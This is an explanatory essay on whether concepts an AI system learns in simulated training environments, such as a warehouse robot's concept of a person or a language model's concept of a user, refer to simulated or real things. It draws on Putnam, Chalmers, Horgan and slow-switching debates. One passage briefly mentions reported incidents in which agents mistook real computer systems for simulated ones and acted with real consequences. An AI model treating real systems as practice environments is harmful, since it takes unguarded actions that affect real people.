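# What concepts learned in simulated training environments refer to, and whether they transfer to the real world

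## The question, and three ways of reading it

Before deployment, many artificial intelligence systems learn in a simulated training environment, a program that supplies the system's inputs and responds to its actions in place of the real world. Some of these programs contain simulated people. A system that learns among them may acquire something like a concept of a person, and perhaps something like a concept of harm if the program takes points away whenever a simulated person gets hurt. It is an open question whether these concepts refer to the simulated people, the real people the system meets later, or both. The answer may affect what the system does outside the simulation.

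Philosophers of language and mind have long argued over how words and thoughts refer to things. Engineers measure whether a skill learned in simulation still works in the real world. The two groups mostly answer different questions, though their findings can look like rival answers to the same one. A single example helps distinguish these questions.

### A robot among simulated people

A robot that carries goods around a warehouse might be controlled by a neural network that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. The network starts with random settings and is trained in a simulator, so whatever it learns about people it learns there. Several times a second, the simulator computes what the robot's sensors would register, the network outputs a speed and a direction, and the simulator works out the consequences and returns a score. Reaching the goal adds points, and hitting a person subtracts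 many. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more common. When the scores are good enough, the engineers copy the network onto a physical robot that operates among real people.

Nearly every part of this exists. In *IndustryNav*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built 24 simulated warehouses where workers, forklifts and other robots move about and sometimes block the way. The controllers that learn there receive depth images, the robot's position and heading, and the position of its target. Invisible shapes around each obstacle stop the robot when it touches them.

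*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the whole example. The robot carries a laser scanner close to the ground, so it mostly detects people's shins. The simulator therefore represents each pedestrian as two discs, each 8 centimetres in radius, that the laser can hit, and two rectangular shoes, 30 centimetres long, that the laser misses but the program uses to detect collisions. The penalty is 50 points for driving into a pedestrian who is in view ahead and 30 for hitting a wall or another obstacle. During training the simulated pedestrians ignore the robot, so the network cannot rely on them to step aside. The researchers then loaded the trained network, unchanged, onto a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, and let it drive indoors among real people.

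Other simulators model people in more detail. *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives each pedestrian a body with 24 driven joints, a skin for photorealistic rendering, and movements learned from recordings of real people. It also explains that engineers use simulated people because the scene is easy to rearrange, nobody has to label recordings by hand, and a robot that is still learning can make mistakes without putting anyone at risk. Whether the figure in the program is crude or lifelike, it is a simulated counterpart of a person, meaning that it plays the part in the simulation that a real person plays in the world.

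### Having a concept, and the concept being about something

The controller has a concept of a person, in the modest sense required for this example, if it has an internal state (some pattern of activity in the network) that tracks people and guides what the robot does.

Both halves of that definition matter. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about internal representations, and separates a state that only carries information from one that the system uses. A person's heart rate carries information about how excited the person is, but few would call it a concept of excitement. Similarly, a pattern in the controller might vary with the presence of people but have no effect on the wheels. The robot would then lack the concept, even if a researcher could accurately tell from the network where people were.

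To represent a property, a state must also be able to misrepresent it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes this a separate condition. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) explains that a state can represent something that did not cause it on that occasion. If a trolley activates the robot's person-state, the natural description is still that the robot has mistaken the trolley for a person.

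This is a thin notion of a concept, and some philosophers would require more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main views, on which concepts are mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects (roughly, the meanings of words). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the first as the standard view today. On that view, which the definition above follows, concepts are physical items that carry content much as words on a page do. On the ability view, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. A warehouse controller that draws no inferences about people would probably not have the concept of a person by that standard. A reader who finds "concept" too strong a word for what the robot has can substitute "person-tracking state" without changing the problem.

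A robot can avoid people with no such state. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) describes industrial robots whose perception is largely geometric, so that any obstacle is an occupied cell in a map. Such a robot stops for a worker in the same way as for a stack of crates. The scoring used by Vaglio and colleagues gives people and walls different penalties, so a network that told them apart could score better. Researchers have to examine a given network to find out whether it does tell them apart.

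The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) defines reference as a relation between representational items and objects or properties. The name "Barack Obama" refers to one man, who is its referent. Concepts, mental maps and pictures can refer too. A general concept such as *person* applies to many things, and the set of those things is its extension.

A state's content is what it represents, and so what would have to be the case for the state to be correct. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who sees an approaching cab and can then get out of its way or hail it. A popular explanation of how the cab can shape the person's plans is that the person is in a mental state with the approaching cab as its content. Two concepts can differ in content but share an extension, which is the set of things they are true of. In a warehouse where every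 worker wears a reflective vest and nothing else has one on, *worker* and *thing with a vest on* have the same extension. They still differ in content, because if somebody draped a vest over a chair, the chair would be a thing with a vest on but not a worker.

### Three questions under one word

Suppose someone asks whether the robot's concept of a person carries over to the real warehouse. That could mean any of the following.

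- What is the concept about? Its extension might contain simulated pedestrians, real ones, or both.
- What sets it off? These are the things that in fact switch the internal state on, whether or not they belong in the extension.
- What does it make the system do? With the state on, the robot might brake, swerve or carry on.

The answers can differ in ordinary life, as when a driver slows down for a cardboard policeman. The driver's thought is about the police, but a piece of cardboard caused it, and the driver still brakes.

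Now suppose that the robot's concept is only about simulated pedestrians, since those are the only ones it encountered while learning. Real shins return the laser beam much as the simulated discs did, so the state comes on and the robot brakes. Nobody gets hurt, but the robot has, strictly speaking, mistaken a worker for a simulated pedestrian, just as the driver mistook cardboard for the police. Counting successful stops would not reveal this mistake, because a robot whose concept covered real people could brake in all the same places.

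Conversely, a robot may have a concept that is about real people and that real people reliably activate, but this doesn't determine whether it will brake for them. A network might use the same state to predict that the obstacle ahead will walk away by itself, and so keep up its speed where it would have stopped for a pallet. The robot's behaviour depends on what the training score rewarded. In the simulator of Vaglio and colleagues, the penalty for a contact from the side or from behind is only 3.5 points, because the robot could hardly have anticipated it, whereas the penalty for running out of time is 9. Those values are sensible for their purpose, but they concern the same simulated people as the 50-point penalty does. An engineer who changed only these numbers could end up with a robot that recognises people equally well but treats them quite differently.

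Triggers can also fail on their own. An ankle-high laser may not detect the usual pair of moving shins when a worker uses a wheelchair, and moving equipment might produce a similar pattern. These errors do not settle what the concept is about, just as a birdwatcher who overlooks a snipe in the reeds can still have the concept of a snipe.

Successes do not settle the question either. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. Going by correlation alone, the cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture, and plausibly all three at once. The robot's state is similarly ambiguous, because during training it correlates with simulated pedestrians, pairs of small moving discs, and a raised risk of losing 50 points. Many philosophers also hold that what a thought is about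 depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history, a view called content externalism. On this view, inspecting the network alone could not determine what the state represents.

What the warehouse robot's concept of a person refers to probably matters little in practice, as long as the robot brakes. Nothing in the example gives it a state that distinguishes simulated people from real ones, so its behaviour cannot depend on the difference. The question matters more for a system that can tell them apart. If such a system has learned to protect the people in its simulator, whether it also protects real people might depend partly on what its concept of a person covers.

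### A language model in a simulated office

A language model acquires its concepts in the opposite order. It first learns to predict text, most of it written by people and much of it about real people and things. Developers then have it practise in simulated workplaces. This practice is now a large business. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, call reinforcement learning environments central to how the leading laboratories train their models. They cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on these environments in a year.

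*Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what such a workplace can contain. The researchers generated about 64,900 environments, from office work to software engineering and data science, and used them to further train three of Alibaba's Qwen models. In each environment, a program plays a user with a persona, a goal it doesn't reveal at first, and only the knowledge such a user could plausibly have. The program sends messages, corrects misunderstandings, and may replace a source table halfway through the job, so the model has to revisit its work.

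The office itself can also be simulated. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses a prompt that tells a language model to act as "an office environment simulator" and write out the result of each action, so no real application has to run. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes a project on automated cyber defence and penetration testing that is not specific to language models. Its researchers had already built an emulated computer network in a cyber range, a closed facility for security exercises, but actions there took too long for learning by trial and error. They therefore chose to train agents in a simulated network first and evaluate them in the range afterwards.

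Real people shaped how such a model uses the word "user" before any simulated user sent it a message. This may suggest that the word is about real people and that simulated users are like the cardboard policemen, the reverse of the robot's case. Whether long practice with simulated users could change what the word is about is a further question.

Any message that reads as though a person wrote it presumably triggers the concept. How the model then responds, for example whether it asks before deleting a file, depends on its training, as the robot's braking did. The answer may also differ between concepts within a single model. Although a simulated pedestrian is not a pedestrian, a spreadsheet in a simulated office is arguably still a spreadsheet, and some of the tasks Zou and colleagues built start from existing documents such as financial reports. Unlike the robot, the model also has the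 words "simulated" and "real", and its behaviour can depend on which one it applies to its current situation.

### Which evidence bears on which question

Thought experiments about thinkers who live in a simulation, or who move from one world to another without knowing it, bear on what a concept is about. They keep the thinker's inner workings fixed and vary the surroundings, so they can test claims about reference but cannot predict behavior, such as whether a robot will brake. Philosophical theories of content address the same question by proposing what makes a state about one thing rather than another. Arguments over whether language models' words refer to anything also address it.

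Measurements of transfer from simulation to reality concern triggers and conduct. Testing an object detector shows which real things activate a trained state, and testing a physical robot shows what it does in response. Training experiments also concern conduct, because they examine what systems learn to pursue, particularly when two goals require the same behaviour during training but different behaviour later.

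Researchers have also examined models' internal states and answers to see whether models distinguish simulated situations from real ones. That work is relevant to what triggers a concept, and to whether the difference between simulated and real could influence behaviour at all. Incident reports from 2026 describe agents that mistook real computer systems for simulated ones, with real consequences. These reports record what the agents did, so drawing a conclusion about reference from them also requires a theory of content.

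## Thought experiments about thinkers inside a simulation

Much of the support for content externalism comes from a story about a distant planet. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) used it in *The meaning of 'meaning'* to argue that two people can be in the same psychological state and still mean different things by a word. Later philosophers replaced the planet with a computer simulation, which makes the story similar to the warehouse robot's situation.

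### Twin Earth

Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like Earth, and some of its people speak English. But the liquid in its lakes and seas is not H2O but a substance with a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. It tastes like water, quenches thirst and falls as rain, and the people of Twin Earth call it "water".

The year is 1750, when no chemist on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth. Twin Oscar is his exact duplicate on Twin Earth, down to his feelings and inner monologue. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

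1. Oscar and Twin Oscar are in the same psychological state when they use the word "water".
2. Oscar's word has H2O as its extension, and Twin Oscar's has XYZ.
3. So a speaker's psychological state does not by itself determine the extension of the speaker's word.

Someone might reject the second premise by saying that "water" applied to both liquids in 1750 and that its meaning narrowed once chemistry arrived. Putnam replies that such words get their meaning from samples. A speaker points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water". From then on, "water" covers whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided it is also the same liquid as most of what the community calls water. If the glass turns out to hold gin, the speaker withdraws the definition. Scientists may need a long time to find out whether two samples are the same liquid, so an Earth speaker in 1750 who called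 a glass of XYZ "water" would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. If the robot's concept is only about simulated pedestrians, the robot makes the same kind of mistake when it brakes for a real worker.

Cohen (2008), in lecture notes on the argument, describes the rival intuition that visitors to Twin Earth would have discovered another kind of water, as chemists did when they discovered heavy water. He answers that heavy water was already in Earth's own pools, at about one part in 6,500, whereas XYZ is a separate liquid that happens to look and behave similarly. Putnam later wrote, in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982), that whether he treats the Twin Earth word as the same word as the English one depends on why he is interpreting it.

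The original paper also has an example without science fiction. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were identical. Even so, his word "elm" applied to elms and not to beeches, as it did for everyone else. Philosophers call this reliance on other people's usage semantic deference.

### The brain in a vat

Putnam returned to the subject in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), this time with a brain that floats in a vat and receives all its nerve signals from a computer. The case updates an old sceptical argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* sets out the Cartesian version, which starts from the premise that anyone who knows it is sunny must also know that they aren't merely dreaming it. If nobody can know that they aren't dreaming, nobody knows that it is sunny. Replacing the dream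 with a vat seems to make the problem worse, since a brain could spend its whole life in a vat.

Putnam argued that a person can rule out having always been such a brain. His argument can be reconstructed in five steps.

1. A word like "brain" refers to the kind of thing that its user has been in causal contact with, either directly or through the people who passed the word on.
2. Everything that the lifelong envatted brain has ever called a "brain" was part of the simulation.
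3. So its word "brain" doesn't refer to biological brains. At most it refers to simulated ones, and its word "vat" to simulated vats.
4. So its sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is true only if it is a simulated brain in a simulated vat.
5. In the simulation it has an ordinary body and walks around in the open, so the sentence is false.

The sentence is also false for an ordinary person, who has a skull. Neither of them can say it truly. (Someone whose brain went into a vat only yesterday is a different case, because that person's words come from the outside world.)

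The third step is the odd one because the thinker is a biological brain. But it depends on the history of the word "brain", and being a brain does not give a thinker the right sort of contact with brains.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* says it is far from clear what the argument proves. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, reports a widespread complaint that the argument would prove too much. If the meaning of a person's words depends on causes they can't identify, then they apparently don't know what their words mean. Ludwig argues that this doesn't follow.

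This dispute matters less for the robot than for the sceptic, because engineers look at the network from outside and know that its inputs come from a program. They can still use the third step of Putnam's argument, which suggests that a state formed only among simulated people would not be about real people. But that step relies on a causal theory of reference, which is disputed.

### True beliefs about virtual things

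In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), the philosopher David Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He uses the term "matrix", after the film, for an artificially designed computer simulation of a world. A thinker is envatted if its cognitive system receives its inputs from a matrix and sends its outputs to one. The warehouse controller nearly meets this definition during training, but its program simulates less than a whole world.

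Most people's first reaction is that a lifelong inhabitant of a matrix is massively deluded. Chalmers holds that its beliefs are mostly true, and he argues for this with three hypotheses about the ordinary world:

- Computation underlies physics, in the way that physics underlies chemistry.
- Beings outside space and time created the physical world.
- Human minds lie outside physical space but exchange signals with it.

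Each of these hypotheses might be false, but even if true, none would be a reason to stop believing in tables. If physicists discovered bits beneath electrons, they would conclude that electrons are made of bits. Living in a matrix amounts to all three hypotheses being true, with the creators having designed the computation as a simulation of a world. So people who learned that they had always lived in a matrix should still believe in their tables, and conclude that the tables are made of bits.

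Chalmers responds to the objection that a simulation of a table is not a table. He argues that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could also be what underlies physics, regardless of how or why someone implemented it, provided its processes have the right causal connection to someone's experience. Without that connection, the computation is only a simulation.

Suppose a brain in a vat in New York thinks "I am in Tucson". Chalmers says that its word "Tucson" refers to a virtual place, Tucson*, and that it may well be in Tucson*. Similarly, Neo in *The Matrix* is bald in his pod but right to think that he has hair, because his word "hair" refers to virtual hair. These virtual objects exist as patterns of bits inside a computer, but they are not what people outside the simulation mean by "Tucson" or "hair". By the same reasoning, the word "human", used by someone who has always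 lived in a simulation, would refer to virtual humans.

Chalmers says that none of this presupposes the causal theory of reference, which he considers too loose to settle the matter. Even if reference requires some causal connection, that doesn't tell us which connections are enough. "Phlogiston", the name of a substance that early chemists thought escaped from burning things, had rich causal connections to the world and still referred to nothing. The envatted brain's words might seem to refer to nothing in the same way. He therefore starts from judgements about what would exist if the hypothesis were true and draws conclusions about reference from them. He thinks theories of reference should be tested against such judgements.

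Anyone who judges the cases differently can therefore reject Chalmers's argument. He doesn't rely on a causal theory of reference, so such a theory won't change the mind of someone who is convinced that there would be no tables in a matrix. Thought experiments like these help people work out the consequences of judgements about reference that they already find plausible.

### What the inhabitant and the outsider share

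When someone inside a simulation and someone outside it both say "I have hair", they seem to mean the same thing in one way and different things in another. Chalmers explains this with two-dimensional semantics, which gives a sentence two sets of truth conditions.

A sentence's primary and secondary intensions come from two ways of thinking about a possible world. The primary intension gives the sentence's truth value at a world considered as actual, which means supposing that our own world has turned out that way. If it turns out that Earth's lakes have always held XYZ, then water is XYZ. The secondary intension gives the sentence's truth value at a world considered as counterfactual, which means keeping the actual facts fixed and asking what would have been the case. Given that water is in fact H2O, lakes full of XYZ would not have been lakes full of water.

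"I have hair" has the same primary intension for a speaker outside the simulation and a speaker inside it. For both, it is true, roughly, at worlds where the speaker has hair-looking stuff. Its secondary intension differs between them, because the outsider's requires biological hair and the inhabitant's requires computational hair. "There is a human in the aisle" would work the same way. Its primary intension for both speakers is roughly that something with the appearance and behaviour of a human is in the aisle, but its secondary intension concerns biological humans for the outsider and simulated ones for the inhabitant. The two speakers therefore have the same concept of a human if concepts are compared by primary intension, but not if they are compared by secondary intension.

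The shared part, the primary intension, doesn't solve the robot's problem, even though a real worker looks and behaves like a human. It specifies what the robot's word "human" would have referred to if the robot had grown up among real people. But the robot grew up among simulated people, and they fixed what the word refers to. Its word "human" therefore doesn't refer to a real worker, just as Oscar's "water" doesn't refer to XYZ. The primary intension is probably a better guide to behaviour, because twins who share it will respond to the same appearances in the same way.

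### Words that shift and words that don't

An envatted being also thinks that it has friends and performs actions. Chalmers thinks that it does have friends, in our sense of the word, who live in the same virtual environment. He finds it implausible to say instead that it has friends* and performs actions*.

Chalmers calls words like "friend" semantically neutral. A word is neutral if no one can construct a Twin Earth case for it, so that any two twins mean the same by it whatever their surroundings, as long as they aren't deferring to other speakers. "Water" isn't neutral, because it stands for whatever plays a certain role in the speaker's environment and leaves open what that is. "Experience" leaves nothing comparable open. He suggests that the basic neutral concepts are mental ("belief"), causal ("cause"), logical or mathematical ("and", "two") and categorical ("object"). "Friend", "action"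 and "computer" combine several of these.

A neutral word can also be false of an inhabitant's surroundings. Hair* is enough to make Neo right about his hair, but "I have friends" is true only if the apparent friends have minds. They could have minds if they are other envatted people, or if they are programs and computation is enough for consciousness.

The table below applies this criterion to four words that matter for the robot. Chalmers himself does not make these claims.

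| Word | One way of understanding it | Does it shift? | What a lifelong inhabitant's word would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Member of a biological kind, identified by examples | Probably, like "hair" | Simulated humans only |
| Person | Being that thinks and has experiences | Probably not | Any such being, inside or outside; simulated figures only if they have minds |
| Injury | Damage to living tissue | Probably | Simulated damage to simulated bodies, if the program contains any |
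| Harm | Bad experience or loss of welfare | Probably not | Whatever makes a being with experiences or welfare worse off, inside or outside |

The second column matters as much as the third. If "person" means only something that has the bodily form of the examples, it shifts along with "human". If "injury" means any event that stops something from working properly, it may be neutral after all.

The difference could affect what an instruction means. Suppose a lifelong inhabitant of a simulation adopts the rule "never harm a human", with both words understood as in the table. The rule then forbids making simulated humans worse off, and it does not cover real humans. If simulated humans have no experiences or welfare, nothing could break the rule. The rule "never harm a person" would cover real people from the start.

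However, this assumes the inhabitant already has the concept of harm. The criterion concerns what two competent users of a word mean by it, and doesn't imply that losing points for collisions would teach anyone the concept. A network could just as well learn from those points to avoid contact with shapes of a certain kind, and it would then have no concept of harm, neutral or otherwise.

### Neutral words that reach outside

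Chalmers also argues against Putnam using neutral words, whose reference doesn't depend on the speaker's environment. "Brain" may not be neutral, but "envatted" is, so an inhabitant who can't truly think "I am a brain in a vat" can still truly think "I am envatted". Hanley (2016), in *Skepticism revisited*, accepts that virtual objects are possible but argues that this neutrality creates problems.

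Hanley suggests that neutral words name functional kinds, which depend on what a thing does, while shifting words name structural kinds, which depend on what it is made of. He also points out that a name refers to one individual, whereas a word for a kind covers instances the speaker has never had contact with. A neutral word used inside a simulation may therefore apply to things outside it.

Suppose someone in a matrix believes "I am not envatted". The belief seems true because, in the simulated world, the person has a body and isn't in any vat. It also seems false, because "envatted" means the same inside the simulation as outside and the person is in fact envatted. Hanley thinks "desert" and "city" may be as neutral as "friend". If so, a brain in a vat in Tucson that believes it is not in a desert city may be both right and wrong, or something stranger. He calls this predicament semantic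 strangeness.

"Harm" would behave similarly. Suppose an inhabitant looks around a peaceful simulated street and thinks "nobody here is suffering harm", while a technician next to the vat trips and breaks a wrist. A natural reply is that "here" refers to the street, because the inhabitant's inputs come from there. Chalmers similarly places the being's actions and friends in its own environment. Hanley anticipates this kind of answer and responds that a thinker can drop the restriction to its own environment and believe "there is no world in which I am envatted", which is false. Likewise, "nobody anywhere is suffering harm" would be false because of the technician.

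Hanley's objection is a problem for Chalmers's reply to the sceptic, because it implies that people in a simulation would still have some false beliefs. It is much less of a problem for the robot. A concept formed in a simulation can be about real people only if it applies to things its owner has not encountered, and the objection assumes that neutral concepts do.

Hanley calls one apparent way to avoid the strangeness global structuralism. On this view, every functional kind also has a hidden requirement about what its members are made of, so cities inside a simulation are only cities*. He argues that this doesn't defeat the sceptic, because the simulators' own world might also consist of bits, in which case material would not distinguish things outside the simulation from things inside it. If global structuralism were true, it would remove the neutral rows from the table. "Harm" would become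 harm*, and an inhabitant's concern about it would not extend to anything outside the program. The neutral rows therefore depend on whether harm and persons can occur in any material, which is close to the question of whether a computation can have experiences. Chalmers leaves that question open in the 2003 paper.

### Whether simulated things can be referents

The philosopher Terry Horgan objects to the view that the ordinary words of someone inside a simulation refer to virtual things. Chalmers describes the objection and replies to it in *The Simulation Hypothesis*. According to Horgan, experience acquaints people directly with certain properties, especially spatial ones. A brain in a vat has the same experiences and attributes the same properties to its surroundings, but nothing around it has them, so he argues that its beliefs are mostly false.

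Chalmers responds by separating two kinds of content. Experience presents an apple as having a simple, primitive redness, which he calls Edenic, after the garden of Eden. Science has shown that apples have no such property, but they are still red in the ordinary sense, because they have whatever physical property plays the role of redness. He thinks relativity showed much the same about space. The Edenic content of experience is false both inside and outside a simulation, but ordinary beliefs can be true in both.

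Horgan accepts a division like this for colour, but denies that it would make an inhabitant's spatial judgements true. He argues that a simulation fails "reference-eligibility constraints", the conditions something must meet to count as a referent. One of them is that the objects people perceive must have the properties in question, and he thinks people in a simulation don't perceive genuine objects. Chalmers replies that these constraints and their justification are far from clear, and that they seem to be theoretical claims rather than something obvious from experience. He adds that he has argued at length that people in virtual reality perceive real digital objects.

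Neither side seems able to settle the dispute, since neither has an independent test of what is eligible. If Horgan is right, an inhabitant's word "human" does not refer to simulated humans, which rules out one possible answer to the question about the robot. It wouldn't follow that the robot's concept refers to real people. In Horgan's account, the envatted brain shares spatial properties with everyone else because it has the same experiences, and that explanation would not extend to a network that has no experiences.

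### Evaluative words

Horgan and Mark Timmons have also argued that moral words resist the kind of shift that "water" undergoes. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* sets out their case against the philosopher Richard Boyd. On Boyd's theory, a word refers to a property if people's dealings with that property tend to make what they say with the word more accurate about it over time. "Good" might refer in this way to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life.

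Horgan and Timmons imagine Moral Twin Earth, where people use the word "right" much as people on Earth do. They apply it to actions and institutions, are usually disposed to do what they call right, and give it special weight when deciding what to do. But a different property governs their use of the word. For example, the property might come from a consequentialist theory on Earth, where outcomes make actions right, and from a deontological theory on Moral Twin Earth, where duties or rules have a weight of their own. Boyd's theory implies that an Earth speaker who calls an action right and a Moral Twin Earth speaker who denies it are not contradicting each other, but Horgan and Timmons think they obviously are. Two chemists from Earth and Twin Earth would presumably stop arguing about what is "water" once they had compared formulas, whereas the two moralists would keep arguing.

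Many philosophers conclude from the case that a moral concept's content depends at least partly on its practical role, meaning its connection to intentions, emotions and decisions. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* also describes a stronger claim, called referential stability, that all concepts with the same practical role must refer to the same property.

The scoring used by Vaglio and colleagues penalises a head-on collision with a pedestrian far more than contact from the side or behind. An inhabitant of a simulation with a full moral vocabulary might grow up under these penalties and come to think that only head-on collisions are seriously wrong. If the penalties determine what its word "wrong" refers to, the word refers to a different property, wrong*, and the inhabitant may be correct about it. If referential stability holds, the word refers to wrongness, and the inhabitant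 is mistaken about the pedestrians it hits from the side. Stability would therefore mean that the inhabitant is talking about the same thing as everyone else, but it wouldn't improve the inhabitant's judgements or change how it drives.

The evidence for stability is an intuition about disagreement, and philosophers have responded to it in many ways. The intuition also concerns people who advise each other, feel guilt and deliberate. A controller that only turns sensor readings into wheel speeds does none of these things. "Harm" is a less clear case than "right" because calling something a harm both describes a loss and counts against whatever causes it.

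### How much a simulation has to contain

The thinker in each of these cases has beliefs, and in most of them it also uses a language. Oscar's word covers only H2O because he intends it to apply to whatever is the same liquid as his samples. The warehouse controller has no such intention, and nothing described so far limits its person-state to things of the same kind as the simulated pedestrians, or makes it an error for the state to activate for a real one. Causal and functional theories of content are attempts to find a substitute for this intention.

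The cases also assume that the simulation contains things for the thinker to refer to. Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, bases his position on the claim that a world and a simulation of it have much the same causal structure. The earlier paper requires a computational element for every particle. Champagne (2026), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, objects that this reasoning starts from perfect and permanent simulations, which engineers may not always be able to build. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, thinks we should take seriously the possibility of living in a small or brief simulation.

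Chalmers also considers less complete simulations. One covers only the inhabitant's neighbourhood, and another tracks the shape, position and colour of tables and books without simulating any particles. He thinks that the tables and books still exist in both, and that the inhabitant is wrong only about distant places in the first and about physics in the second. This view seems broad enough to include a training simulator. *Virtual Realism* (2019) supports a similar conclusion, arguing that if virtual objects are real, the objects in scientific simulations should be real too.

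On the other hand, *Virtual Reality* compares existing virtual objects to theatre props. A virtual calculator stands for a calculator, and its makers implement only as much of it as the experience requires. Simulated pedestrians are similar. In the simulator of Vaglio and colleagues, a pedestrian is two discs and two rectangles. It resembles a person in how it reflects a laser at ankle height and how it moves across the floor, but nothing in it corresponds to a knee or a lung. Saying that the network refers to virtual humans may therefore overstate what the program contains, since the available referents are pairs of moving discs. The more lifelike figures in *NavIsaacLab* are better candidates for virtual humans, though they too have little internal structure.

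"Injury" has less to refer to in the disc simulator than "human" does. In a full matrix, as Chalmers says, virtual germs cause virtual disease. A collision in the disc simulator lowers a score but damages nothing that corresponds to tissue, so an inhabitant's word for injury would have nothing to refer to. The only trace of injury available to the network during training is the drop in score.

Some items in a simulated office are probably the real thing, and others may not be. A spreadsheet file in a practice environment has the same cells and formulas as any other, and Chalmers counts "computer" as neutral, so "spreadsheet" probably is too. If a language model only writes out what an application would have displayed, there may be a description of a file but no file, and the comparison with a theatre prop fits better. If "person" means a being with experiences, the simulated user is a person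 only if the program that plays it has experiences, however convincing its messages are.

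## Thought experiments about thinkers who change worlds

Unlike the brain in Putnam's vat and the lifelong inhabitants of Chalmers's matrix, the warehouse robot leaves its simulation. Once the engineers copy its network onto a physical machine, its inputs come from a real floor with real workers on it. Philosophers have also written about thinkers who unknowingly move to a place that looks like the old one and keep using the same words. They disagree about whether and when those words come to be about the new surroundings.

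### One day in a simulation

Chalmers contrasts the lifelong inhabitant of a matrix with someone who lived an ordinary life until last night, when they were secretly hooked up to a simulation of a trip to Las Vegas. The lifelong inhabitant's beliefs are mostly true, but the newcomer's belief "I am in a casino" is false, because the newcomer is in a laboratory in Tucson. Chalmers attributes the difference to people's conception of external reality being anchored to the reality in which they have lived most of their lives. The newcomer's "Las Vegas" still means the city in Nevada. The newcomer's older beliefs, such as that the oceans contain water, remain true, and only those formed in the simulation are false.

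Chalmers sets aside the characters in the film who travel between the Matrix and the outside world, but his explanation seems to work in reverse. Someone who grew up in a simulation and woke up outside it yesterday would still have concepts that refer to simulated things. This person would see a biological human, think "that is a human" and be wrong, although their memories of a virtual childhood would still be true. Semantically neutral words such as "friend" would still apply outside the simulation. By this reasoning, the robot's person-state is still about simulated pedestrians when the robot first starts work in the real world, unless that state is neutral.

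The physical robot could be seen as a new individual that hasn't travelled anywhere, since it is a new machine that starts with a copy of a finished network. Even so, the casino case in reverse is probably a better comparison than another of Chalmers's cases, in which a person and a matrix both came into existence recently and the person remembers a life that never happened. Chalmers thinks this person is mostly right about the present and wrong about the past. If the robot were like this person, its concept would be about real workers from the start. But Chalmers says the newcomer to the casino differs from this person because a real past helped fix what the newcomer's thoughts are about. The robot's network also has such a past, since a simulator really ran and its scores shaped the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does.

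A language model learns from real people's text before it practises in simulated offices, so it is closer to Chalmers's version of the casino case. If that text fixes what the model's word "user" refers to, the word still refers to real users during the practice, at least at first.

### Slow switching

The philosophers Tyler Burge (1988) and Paul Boghossian (1989) discuss a thinker who stays in the new place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) uses the example of Oscar, whom a secret government operative might move to Twin Earth while Oscar is asleep. He wakes up, notices nothing and carries on as usual.

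- Just after the move, Oscar's word "water" still refers to H2O. When he points at a glass of XYZ and calls it "water", he is mistaken.
- As time passes, he gets into the habit of using the word around XYZ and of talking about XYZ with the locals.
- After long residence, his word refers to XYZ, and he is right to call the contents of the glass "water". He never decided to change the word's meaning.

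This is called slow switching. Jackman, in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, describes the change as taking a number of years, but no particular length is part of the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* reports a difficulty that Jane Heal raised in 1998. During the first few days, Oscar might explain what he means by "water" by mentioning the stuff in this glass, the stuff he bathed in last week and the stuff he skated on last winter. Some of his examples are XYZ and some are H2O. Heal's answer to when the switch is complete uses Putnam's idea that samples set the standard for a word. The switch happens when samples from the new place, which Oscar remembers and can identify again, have taken over that role. Her answer is hard to apply to the warehouse controller, which may not remember any particular pedestrian.

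An everyday example is an American who moves to England, where the words "chicory" and "endive" are swapped, and who may use them for a while without noticing the difference. Jackman thinks that merely being in England would not change what the American's word means, but that talking about chicory a lot there, and not at all back home, might change it.

### Replacement or addition

Philosophers disagree about what happens to Oscar's old concept if his word does change meaning. Peter Ludlow and Anthony Brueckner adopted the replacement view in the 1990s, on which the XYZ concept entirely replaces the old one. Burge, Boghossian and John Gibbons favour the addition view, on which Oscar keeps the old concept and gains a second one that he can't tell apart from it. On this view, his word "water" means H2O when he reminisces about his childhood and XYZ when he orders a drink.

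A single sentence can pose a problem for both readings. Suppose Oscar says that he now drinks only water, but that years ago he drank water with gin in it. The first "water" seems to mean XYZ, because that is what he drinks now, and the second should mean the same because he is comparing the two periods. But someone could equally start with the second, which reports a memory of H2O, and conclude that the first also means H2O. Heal thinks the better interpretation may depend on the interpreter's purposes. Sanford Goldberg tentatively suggests interpreting speakers by their current surroundings unless there is a reason not to, such as their having only just arrived.

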